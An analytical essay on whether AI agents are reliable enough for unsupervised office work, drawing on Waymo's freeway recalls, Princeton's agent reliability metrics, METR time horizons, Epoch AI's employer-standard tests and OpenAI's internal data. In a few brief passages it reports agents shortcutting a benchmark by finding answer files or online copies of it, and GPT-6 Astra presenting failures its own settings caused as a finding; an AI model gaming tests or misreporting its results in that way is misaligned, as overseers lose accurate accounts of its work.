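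The limits have also tightened again. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and suspended them in May 2026, after several cars drove into sections closed for construction. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) describes their gradual return from July. The same problem then recurred. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state barred the cars from its freeways on 11 November, when Waymo was operating in 15 US cities. The company stopped freeway rides everywhere and issued two recalls, one for closed lanes and one for manual traffic control, such as police hand signals. The recalls covered all 4,488 of its cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

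Waymo had an excellent average record but lost access to freeways over incidents in closed lanes that, Waymo said, had caused no collisions or injuries. The average came from surface streets and was a poor guide to how the cars would behave around freeway construction. An inbox agent could have the same trouble if it handled ordinary invoices almost perfectly but kept making the same mistake with one unusual kind.

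### Where the comparison with software agents fails

A robotaxi has one job, a few controls and an obvious measure of failure, while an inbox agent has to handle tasks its owner never listed, and some of its failures look like successes for months. Robotaxi companies must report their crashes to the federal government, but researchers at Princeton University are still calling for an incident-reporting system for agents, modelled on aviation's.

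Self-driving cars also spread slowly, because Waymo needs a vehicle for every copy of its driver and a permit before it can remove the person behind the wheel. In California, 36 companies have permits to test with a driver and only six have permits to test without one, according to the California State Assembly. Cruise, a former rival of Waymo, lost its permits for driverless operation. A software company can put a new agent into thousands of inboxes in a day. Agents could therefore spread much faster than robotaxis did, but their developers would have less time to find rare faults before the agents were in wide use.

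Most office mistakes don't injure anyone, so by the break-even rule agents can often manage with fewer nines of reliability than self-driving cars. An agent can also stop and wait for an answer with little harm, while a car that stops in the road becomes a hazard.

### Whether matching a careful person is enough

It may seem unreasonable to require an agent to fail less often than a careful person. Waymo cites a modelling study by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, in which releasing driverless cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, the association of US state highway safety offices, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect autonomous vehicles to be "flawless" while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

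The argument carries over to office work that someone has to do anyway. If a clerk's failure rate is p_h, and the owner saves S on each task by using the agent, the agent is the better choice when

p < p_h + S / C

Suppose the clerk gets 0.5% of invoices wrong and the agent saves $19 on each. If a failure costs $2,000, the agent can fail on 1.45% of invoices, nearly three times as many as the clerk, and still save money. If a failure costs $200,000, the limit is 0.51%, so the agent has to be almost as reliable as the clerk. But the clerk's own mistakes would then cost an average of $1,000 per invoice, so a sensible company would already require a second signature, and the agent would have to match the combined reliability of the clerk and the second signatory.

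The standard also depends on which people the agent is compared with. Waymo compares its cars' crash rate with that of all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Its research on avoiding collisions uses a sober, attentive driver as a benchmark, but the company can't readily calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Its road data show that its cars crash less often than the average driver, but not whether they crash less often than a careful one.

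A more serious objection is that copies of an agent all make the same mistakes, whereas human clerks each have their own bad habits. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026) describes an earlier recall of all 3,871 cars that used one version of Waymo's driving system, because any of them might have driven at speed into a freeway construction zone.

Suppose companies use one agent for a million payments a month and it fails on one in 1,000. They can expect 1,000 failures in an average month, whether or not the failures are related. But the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical month strays from that average, is

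√(N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ))

where N is the number of payments and ρ is the correlation between failures on any two of them. If failures are independent, the standard deviation is about 32, and nearly every month has between 900 and 1,100 failures. With a correlation of just 0.001, it rises to about 1,000, so some months could have several thousand. The owner of one inbox has little reason to care about this. A bank or a regulator does, because 5,000 wrong payments in one afternoon are much harder to trace and reverse than the same number spread over five months. They could reasonably demand a lower failure rate than any single owner would.

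Shared faults are also easier to fix, since one update can reach every copy. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo had completed its update for manual traffic control before it announced the recall. But federal investigators are looking into whether an earlier update failed to stop the cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed that update.

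Critics also object that nobody can hold an agent responsible, because it has nothing to lose, unlike a clerk who knows that repeatedly paying thieves could get them fired. The law can still hold the agent's owner responsible. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer, and Princeton University takes the ruling to mean that organisations are liable for what their agents produce. Liability matters to the break-even rule because an owner who never has to pay for harm to other people will leave that harm out of C and tolerate too many failures. Liability works less well against a small firm that could never pay for a $200,000 mistake, unless the firm has to buy insurance first.

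## Whether reliability rises along with capability

If reliability improves as models become more capable, an owner whose agent is one nine short of the reliability it needs could wait for a better model. If reliability lags, rising benchmark scores will make agents look readier for unsupervised work than they are. Rabanser and colleagues, who have tested this more thoroughly than anyone else, conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Their data support a more mixed answer, which depends largely on whether a measure of reliability should give an agent credit for failing less often.

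### How the Princeton study worked

The team tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each question has one short correct answer, and people typically get more than 90% right. In the airline part of τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up records and changes bookings under the airline's rules. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. It has a fixed set of tools on τ-bench, whereas on GAIA it has to navigate the internet on its own.

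The protocol was to run every task five times under identical conditions. The team set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where the provider allowed it. The remaining variation came from sources such as the order in which busy servers add up numbers. Agents in everyday use often run at higher temperatures, so they may be less consistent than the ones in the study.

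The team then had GPT-4o reword each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and asides. In other runs, tools returned errors, or the software renamed data fields and changed date formats. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the transcripts for broken rules, such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check.

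### Scores that set accuracy aside

Rabanser and colleagues turned these runs into twelve metrics, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The most important for unsupervised work is outcome consistency:

C = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task that the agent solves in half of its runs scores 0, because its result is as unpredictable as a coin toss. A task it solves in 90% of runs scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64. A task it always solves or never solves scores 1.

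An agent can therefore get a high consistency score by failing consistently. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* results page lists an accuracy of 20.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.76 for that model, the oldest in the study. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page lists an accuracy of 60.3% and an outcome consistency of 0.80 for the much newer model. Consistency hardly changed even though accuracy almost tripled, because Claude 3 Haiku failed most of the same tasks every time.

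The overall consistency score also counts how similar the agent's actions are from run to run, whether it takes them in the same order, and how much its costs vary. Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. The score for predictability is based on the agent's stated confidence:

P = 1 − average of (c − y)²

where c is the confidence as a fraction and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Two separate skills affect this score. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it claims 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident about its successes than about its failures. An inbox agent that claimed 70% confidence on every invoice could be perfectly calibrated and still give its owner no idea which invoices to check.

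Overall reliability is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Safety has its own score.

### What improved and what didn't

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's results website, ranks the 15 agents by overall reliability. Averaging its figures for the top five and the bottom five gives:

| | Five most reliable | Five least reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76% | 38% |
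| Consistency | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Predictability | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Overall reliability | 0.85 | 0.73 |

More capable agents tend to be more reliable. Across all 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is 0.92, where 1 is a perfect correlation. But agents with twice the accuracy are only modestly more reliable, and the gains are very uneven.

Consistency improved least. Outcome consistency, averaged across the two benchmarks, ranged from 0.55 for the worst agent to 0.87 for the best. Agents mostly chose the same kinds of action from one run to the next but took them in different orders, and their costs varied widely, especially on GAIA. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models can solve a problem in more ways, so their runs can vary more.

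Calibration improved noticeably, but discrimination did not. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA shows this pattern in Google's models. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash, calibration rose from 0.63 to 0.79 while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57, not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, calibration rose from 0.71 to 0.79 and discrimination slipped from 0.75 to 0.72. The newer models make far fewer mistakes, but their confidence scores are worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The easy failures, which an agent can recognise, may disappear first. On τ-bench, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could raise their accuracy even modestly by declining the tasks on which their confidence was lowest.

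If an inbox agent with a discrimination score of 0.57 referred doubtful payments to a person, it would refer many good payments and let many bad ones through.

Robustness was high throughout, except when the team reworded the instructions. The top-ranked agent on GAIA then kept only 77% of its normal accuracy, which would mean a drop from 68.5% to about 53%. Nearly all the agents coped well with broken tools, but that test was mild. One call in five had a fault, and in the paper's pseudocode the test software then retried automatically up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. Only about 2% of calls would have ended in an error that the agent had to handle.

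The clearest progress was in safety. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of its τ-bench runs, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2. The average severity of a violation was 0.70 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.63 for GPT-5.2, so nearly all the gain came from fewer violations rather than milder ones. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation for every model, which is discouraging for an agent that would pay bills.

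### Structured and open-ended tasks

The study's moderate gains on structured tasks came from τ-bench, and the barely visible ones on open-ended tasks from GAIA. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google allows a comparison of two generations of the same product lines:

| Model | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench reliability | GAIA accuracy | GAIA reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 0.72 | 46.7% | 0.74 |
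| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.86 | 79.2% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.81 | 52.5% | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.86 | 76.2% | 0.82 |

Since no score can exceed 1, a fairer measure of progress is how much of the remaining gap to 1 each new model closed. On τ-bench, the Flash line closed 53% of its accuracy gap and 50% of its reliability gap, so reliability barely lagged. On GAIA, it closed 61% of its accuracy gap but only 38% of its reliability gap. The Pro line closed half of its accuracy gap on GAIA and less than a fifth of its reliability gap. Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate on GAIA than their predecessors but no more reliable.

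A plausible explanation is that τ-bench gives agents fewer ways to go wrong. However a customer words a request, only a few sequences of tool calls make sense, and the customer's replies help the agent judge whether it is on the right track. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the question can lead the agent to a different web search and different pages. If so, agents may look dependable in a structured trial but be fragile in an open setting. Two benchmarks can't establish this, however, because GAIA and τ-bench also differ in difficulty and in many other ways.

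### How the scoring affects the result

In engineering, reliability normally means the probability that a system works without failure for a given time in given conditions. By that definition, an agent that fails less often is more reliable, so it would be hard to find reliability lagging behind accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can apply this definition to agents yet, because it is unclear whether reaching the right result by an unsafe route counts as a failure, and because nobody can list the tasks and conditions an agent will meet. They therefore measure the pattern of failures and deliberately exclude their number.

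This choice can hide a large practical improvement. Suppose an agent solves every task 20% of the time, and its successor solves every task 80% of the time. Outcome consistency is 0.36 for both, but the chance of five successes in a row on a task rises from 0.03% to 33%. Most owners would call that a gain in reliability.

The scoring also has the opposite flaw, because accuracy still affects some of the metrics. An agent that claims total confidence in everything gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy. If it becomes more accurate, its predictability score rises even though it still claims total confidence in everything. Predictability accounts for almost two thirds of the difference in overall reliability between the top five agents and the bottom five, so part of the progress in the reliability scores is progress in accuracy.

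Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of metrics is partly subjective. They settled the list before running the experiments to avoid choosing metrics that would favour their hypothesis. They also accept that a perfectly accurate agent would be perfectly consistent, but note that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

### Succeeding again on the same task

An owner who cares about both the number of failures and their pattern can use pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts succeed. The Princeton results are detailed enough to work it out for several recent models. Because (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), the average of p(1 − p) over all tasks is (1 − C)/4. That is roughly the chance that an agent succeeds on one run and fails on the next. With only five runs per task, the best estimate is a quarter larger, which gives

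pass^2 = A − 5(1 − C)/16

where A is accuracy. Dividing pass^2 by accuracy gives the chance that an agent which has just solved a task will solve it again. On GAIA, the figures come out as follows:

| Model | Released | Accuracy | pass^2 | Chance of repeating a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 52.5% | 44% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 46.7% | 38% | 82% |
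| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 76.2% | 71% | 93% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 62.8% | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 79.2% | 74% | 94% |

Google's models improved a lot by this measure. After a success, the chance that the Flash model would fail its next attempt at the same task fell from 18% to 6% in 13 months. The improvement looks much smaller when measured by outcome consistency, which rose from 0.73 to 0.84. But a more capable model is not always more consistent. GPT-5.5 is less likely to repeat a success than either of Google's models from a year earlier, even though it is more accurate than both. Its outcome consistency of 0.60 means that it had mixed results on between 42% and 63% of the questions, compared with 17% to 25% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

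The published τ-bench scores allow an estimate of pass^3, the share of tasks an agent solves in all three runs. The protocol calls for five runs per task, but the scores are consistent only with three. GPT-5.2's accuracy of 60.3% corresponds to 47 successes in 78 runs, or 26 tasks run three times each. Its outcome consistency of 0.795 means that 20 tasks had the same result every time and six had mixed results. It must therefore have solved 12 or 13 tasks in all three runs, so its pass^3 was between 46% and 50%.

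GPT-5.5 came out four months later. Princeton's *Agent* page for it lists an accuracy of 79.5%, or 62 successes. The same arithmetic implies that it solved 18 or 19 tasks every time, for a pass^3 of 69% to 73%. Accuracy rose by 19 percentage points and pass^3 by at least as much. If GPT-5.5 had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^3 would have been only 50%, so its failures are concentrated on particular tasks. It still failed more than a quarter of the tasks at least once in three attempts.

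Agents are least consistent on tasks near the limit of their ability, which fits Claude Opus 4.6's mixed results on METR's longest software tasks. As models improve, agents become dependable on tasks that used to give mixed results, and the mixed results shift to harder ones. A benchmark that keeps getting harder will therefore always show a reliability problem, even if agents have become very dependable on the older tasks. METR's 50% and 80% time horizons have also grown in parallel, which suggests that reliability on tasks of a given length improves along with capability.

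*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tests agents in much the same way as the Princeton team, with repeated runs, reworded tasks and broken tools. But its scoring builds on pass^k, so an agent gets credit for consistency only when it succeeds. That seems a better guide for an owner deciding whether to hand over a job. The Princeton scores are more useful to a developer who wants to know why an agent falls short.

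The pass^k results confirm a large gap between what agents can do once and what they do every time. Reliability lags capability if this gap stays the same or grows as accuracy rises. The gap alone doesn't show a lag, because pass^k is lower than accuracy for any agent with mixed results. On GAIA, the difference between accuracy and pass^2 shrank from about 8 percentage points to 5 between Google's two generations, but it is more than 12 for GPT-5.5. So repeated success rises with capability in most of these comparisons, but at different rates for different developers. Discrimination and sensitivity to wording provide stronger evidence of a lag.

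### Few tasks and one scaffold

All of these results rest on a small number of tasks, especially those from τ-bench. That benchmark originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers found errors in 24 of them. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench lists answer keys with the wrong passenger details, answers that required cancelling flights against the airline's policy, and bookings for dates already in the past. An agent that handled such a task correctly would get a failing mark, and if it was confident, it would also seem overconfident. Princeton gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a reliability of 0.74 on all 50 tasks and 0.81 on the 26 without known errors. Removing the faulty tasks therefore raised the model's score by 0.07, more than the 0.05 gained by replacing it with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

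With 26 tasks, each task accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy. The difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash on τ-bench is one run out of 78. Discrimination is even less certain, because it depends on comparing successes with failures and the best agents have few failures. GPT-5.5 had 16, and with that number, an agent whose confidence was unrelated to its success could easily score anywhere from 0.34 to 0.66 on discrimination.

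Agents also look more consistent than they are when they are tested on too few runs, just as a fair coin tossed three times lands the same way every time in one out of four trials. If an agent solves a task half the time, its outcome consistency on that task should be 0, but on average it will score 0.2 after five runs and 0.33 after three. Princeton describes the metric as a summary of the runs that took place, not an estimate of the agent's underlying behaviour. An owner needs that estimate to predict how the agent will perform in future runs.

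The team has corrected this metric once. The original formula scored any task with mixed results as 0, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five looked as erratic as one that succeeded half the time. The first version of the study reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75%, which makes agents look more erratic than the corrected scores do.

In the original GAIA set-up, agents could find the answers in a file on the same computer, and many went straight to websites that hosted copies of the benchmark. The scaffold also failed on every task with a spreadsheet because a software component was missing. A fault like that lowers accuracy but raises outcome consistency, since the agent fails every time. The team fixed these problems for the final version.

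The study also used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and the choice of scaffold can greatly affect accuracy. Princeton's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* page gives the model's scores on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results. The model scored 33% with the general-purpose scaffold that the reliability study used for GAIA, and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. Nobody has shown that consistency or discrimination would change as much. Rabanser and colleagues expect that other scaffolds could produce very different reliability profiles, and plan to test Claude Code and its OpenAI counterpart, Codex.

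The tracker has no models newer than those in the final paper. The most recent is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026, and the team hadn't yet tested Claude Opus 4.8. It is therefore unknown whether later models have followed the same pattern.

### Extending the trend

Reliability could still be improving quickly even if it lags behind accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues reject the straight-line projection of full reliability in about three years, partly because they expect each additional nine (going from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9%) to be equally hard. A straight line would also eventually pass 100%, so the trend has to flatten.

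Reliability projections for Google's models on GAIA depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, the distance from a perfect reliability score fell from 0.26 to 0.16 in 13 months. If it kept falling by the same amount, it would reach zero in less than two years. If it kept falling by the same *proportion*, it would take about 11 years to reach 0.001. For the Pro line, the same projections give about four years and about 24 years. With only two models in each line, we can't tell which curve is right.

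However, an agent may not need a near-perfect consistency score. A third of the score depends on whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order, and another third on whether its costs are steady. The owner of the inbox wants the right supplier to get the right amount and may not care whether the agent opens the email or the ledger first. A score of 0.999 also would not mean that 99.9% of payments were correct.

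The pace also depends on what developers try to improve. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that calibration and safety rose because companies trained for them, although the companies don't publish enough about their methods to confirm it. Consistency and discrimination may have stagnated because they are harder to improve, or because no one has targeted them yet. If no one has targeted them, developers could reduce much of the lag by working on them now, without waiting for a leap in capability.

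## How agents do on realistic, loosely specified work

Princeton's benchmarks had answer keys, though some of the answers were wrong. When an agent handles a business's email, customers leave out important details, the owner changes the plan midweek, and no program can tell whether a reply was good. Models have learned much of what they can do from tasks that a program can grade, so their success may carry over only partly to this kind of work.

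The research organisation Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and maths. It cautions that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify.

### Tasks that call for judgment

For their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that can't be scored automatically. Newsroom America describes two. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

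Scoring arguments is relevant to office work because an unsupervised agent has to judge the quality of its own work when no automatic check exists. An agent that can't tell a strong argument from a weak one probably can't tell whether its letter to an angry customer makes sense.

Models improved at designing evaluations over the year. METR describes models from a year ago as "clearly below the bar" and newer ones, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar". A model can presumably meet that bar without producing useful designs, since METR's staff wouldn't have used any of them.

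This improvement is hard to turn into a rate because nobody knows how far apart the two labels are. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, adds that the new set contains few judgment tasks and that most of its human completion times are estimates. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to stay hard to establish. Meanwhile, Faisal says models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish verifiable tasks that take a person about a week.

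In follow-up research, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it scored their work as a whole rather than with an algorithm. For example, a program can pass every test and still be too confusing to maintain. Some of the gap between benchmarks and real work therefore appears even on programming tasks, once the work is judged by what an employer would want.

### An employer's standard

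*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested agents on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The agents had to gather context and use tools, as the staff do. Epoch marked the results against a rubric of what it would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task.

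Six leading models took the October test, which covered five categories of work. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the rubric on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

A score of 65% doesn't mean that agents are 65% of the way to doing the job. Hong and colleagues note that models may be meeting the easier items on the rubric, such as suggesting promising research directions, while missing harder ones, such as turning a direction into an experiment someone could run. Meeting the whole rubric is also much harder than meeting most of it. Suppose a task has ten items and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one:

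| Average share of items met | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

These figures show how a model could improve steadily for a long time while its employer kept rejecting nearly all its work, and then become useful quite quickly. They are not forecasts for Epoch's tasks, because real rubric items differ in difficulty and depend on one another.

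Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. This level of reliability is enough for a chart that a colleague will look at before publication, but it would not be enough for payments.

The next generation of models didn't complete the set. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch tested these two models and four others in November, and none met its employee standard. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were the two highest-ranked models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so top benchmark scores were not yet enough for the ordinary work of a small research organisation.

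Epoch's tests are a limited guide to other work. They cover one employer, whose staff decide what counts as good, and an owner with lower standards might accept more of the agents' work. The rubric also scores finished work rather than harm. A cluttered graphic, for example, wastes some of its owner's time, and the owner can see what is wrong with it.

### What goes wrong

In Epoch's tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget (the amount of text they could produce) too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then treated the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do, even though its own settings had caused them.

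An inbox agent could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose it sends payment reminders in a format that many customers' email software blocks. A fifth of the customers never reply, and the agent tells the owner that they are refusing to pay. Every later action, from the polite second reminder to the stern letter, might be competent in itself.

Mistakes like this are different from slips in a long calculation. When a program fails its tests, the agent learns that something is wrong and can try again. Nothing failed visibly in Epoch's experiment, because an empty answer was a possible result, so the agent had to find that result suspicious to catch the mistake.

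Agents also choose the wrong goals. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. It still occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Greater skill does little to fix this, because a more capable agent will just make more progress towards the wrong goal.

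Agents can also fail to meet standards that people recognise but find hard to write down. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style and asked for a new design. The model crammed in so much information that the graphic no longer communicated well, while an Epoch designer produced a simple chart from the same request. The model had enough context in the examples but failed to identify what they had in common.

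In other cases the agent fails because it lacks context. METR compares its benchmark tasks to work for a new hire or freelancer, whereas most jobs rely on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. An agent with good judgment might still get an invoice wrong because it doesn't know about a supplier's discount. The owner could fix that by giving it access to old emails. More access wouldn't have fixed the cluttered graphic, but the two problems are easy to confuse because in both cases the agent seems not to understand the business.

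Polished output makes all these mistakes harder to find. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October. The next day, the company withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised 14 others. Mathematics has an agreed standard of correctness, and many of the proofs came in formal versions that a computer could check. A misjudged business plan might look just as professional, but its readers would have no such standard.

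### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published data on how well its agents do the tasks its researchers give them. These tasks are less tidy than those in a benchmark, though they still lean towards code. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), to produce the data, an AI classifier goes through records of the agents' work, estimates how long each task would have taken a person, and decides whether the agent succeeded.

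From January to July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty, but agents still needed a lot of steering. Even among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had stepped in at least once in more than half. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote, so researchers mostly kept that work for themselves.

OpenAI's November follow-up gave success rates for tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI reports them as follows:

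| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In seven months, the success rate doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones, but the tasks also changed. Researchers may have learned which jobs agents do well and stopped giving them the others, which would raise the success rate even if the models had not improved. Or they may have begun to trust agents with harder jobs, in which case the figures would understate how much the models improved.

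The figures may also overstate the agents' performance, because OpenAI's September analysis left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. Loosely specified tasks are the most likely to be left out for this reason. If a researcher asks an agent for a better idea, reads the answer and ends the session, there is no record of whether the idea was any good.

### How far benchmarks overstate real work

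Naam's comparison is the most direct attempt to measure the gap between agents' performance on benchmarks and on real work. It put benchmark-based 80% horizons at 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's.

Those ratios compare the same models on both sides. When the benchmark side instead uses the best model available on 1 September, Naam gets 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google. Naam also compares the companies' horizons with AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress, and gets ratios of 111 and 114. These last two are better evidence about the scenario than about benchmarks, because the scenario is a forecast.

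The companies' horizons come from data they published on internal use. Google's data is in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. For OpenAI, Faisal quotes an adjusted figure of 16 minutes instead of the central estimate of 12.

A rough check on the OpenAI figure is to fit a logistic curve of the kind METR uses to the two success rates for October, placing each rate at the geometric midpoint of its time band. The curve reaches 50% success at about 2 hours 13 minutes and 80% at about 16 minutes, which agrees with the adjusted estimate. But the shortest tasks in the data take two hours, far longer than 16 minutes, so the 80% figure is sensitive to small errors. If the success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the curve would have reached 80% at 24 minutes.

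The benchmark side of the comparison is no more certain. METR (2026) reports that a main author on its original study published a post in January on the limits of time horizons, warning that many people overstate how precise these estimates are. An index built from benchmarks may also favour the kind of work that benchmarks contain, one of the criticisms Naam answers in an addendum.

A bigger problem is that METR and OpenAI may measure human time differently. METR's times come mostly from newcomers, who in one comparison were 5 to 18 times slower than the code's maintainers. OpenAI's classifier estimates how long "a human" would take. If that means an experienced OpenAI researcher, the same job counts as much shorter in OpenAI's data than it would on METR's scale. Dividing Naam's ratios by 5 to 18 leaves a gap of between 2 and 8 times. That correction is based on a handful of issues from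 a single repository, and it would be too large if the classifier's estimates are for someone less familiar with the project.

Some real tasks may also be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to find the bug behind a strange result when there is no bug. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, but employers can't. If one in ten of OpenAI's tasks was impossible, the October figures would imply an 80% horizon of 26 minutes on the tasks that could be done, instead of 16. Naam lists this objection too, and also the possibility that Anthropic's models are far ahead of OpenAI's and Google's. Anthropic hasn't released data detailed enough to check whether they are.

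For an agent that manages an inbox, though, recognising impossible requests is part of the job. An agent asked for a missing invoice should say that it's missing, and one that invents an invoice has failed, even though no agent could have found the real one.

These corrections could shrink the gap a good deal, but they probably don't remove it. METR's own researchers found that agents do worse on messier tasks and under holistic marking, and Epoch's tests, which don't use time horizons, suggest the same. OpenAI's researchers also have advantages that a small company lacks. They know the models very well, most of their work involves code, and they choose which tasks to hand over. Agents in an ordinary office may well have a shorter time horizon than the agents OpenAI's researchers use.

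### Other tests of paid work

Research laboratories are unusual workplaces, so tests that cover more occupations are a useful check. The Remote Labor Index uses 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields. According to a reader's comment on the post by Hong and colleagues, the best agent around the time of GPT-5 completed 2.5% of the projects well enough to count as automating them, and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. Of the failures, 45.6% involved work below professional quality and 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed files.

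Those scores come from models several generations old, so they are weak evidence of what agents can do today. The reasons agents failed are more informative. Better tools and more careful checking could prevent many of the incomplete and malformed files. The failures where the work was complete but not good enough are closer to what Epoch found in 2026 with much stronger models.

In newer results from ORGWorld, which puts agents through simulated workdays, Fable 5.2 scored 69.6%, while 13 of the 18 models tested scored below 20%. The average would therefore be a poor guide to the best agent an owner could buy, as would last year's best score. The wide spread would also be consistent with rubric scoring, where modest differences between models on each part of a job can produce enormous differences on the whole job. But the simulated workdays are scored, so someone must have decided in advance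 what counts as a good day's work.

The answer also depends on which occupations are tested. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis criticises Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, and OpenAI's GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from an official list of occupations. SemiAnalysis argues that AI's effects are so uneven that a test of frontier models should concentrate on the fields where those effects matter most. Its benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks from 11 such fields, including chip design, finance and law, and leaves out fields such as government and real estate.

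That is a sensible way to compare expensive models, but it is less helpful for deciding whether agents can handle whatever tasks come up, because it leaves out much of the ordinary work that makes a setting unconstrained. The broad selection of tasks in Agents' Last Exam is an advantage for judging this.

The GDPx results also suggest that models aren't always better at work that is easier to verify. Kan and colleagues rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but call it bad at software engineering, the field where automatic checks are most common. Professional software work includes understanding what a client wants and fitting new code into an old system, and a model can struggle with those parts even if it does well on small repairs with tests.

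### A lasting gap or a lag

One reading of this evidence is that agents have a lasting weakness in judgment. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America notes. Developers could therefore keep raising scores on verifiable tasks while agents improved slowly at everything else.

On the other reading, agents improve at a similar rate on loosely specified work and on benchmarks. They would reach each level of performance later on loosely specified work, but would face no particular obstacle. If the remaining gap in horizons is a factor of 2 to 8, that is one to three doublings. Faisal reports that METR's horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, so performance on real work would trail the benchmarks by less than a year.

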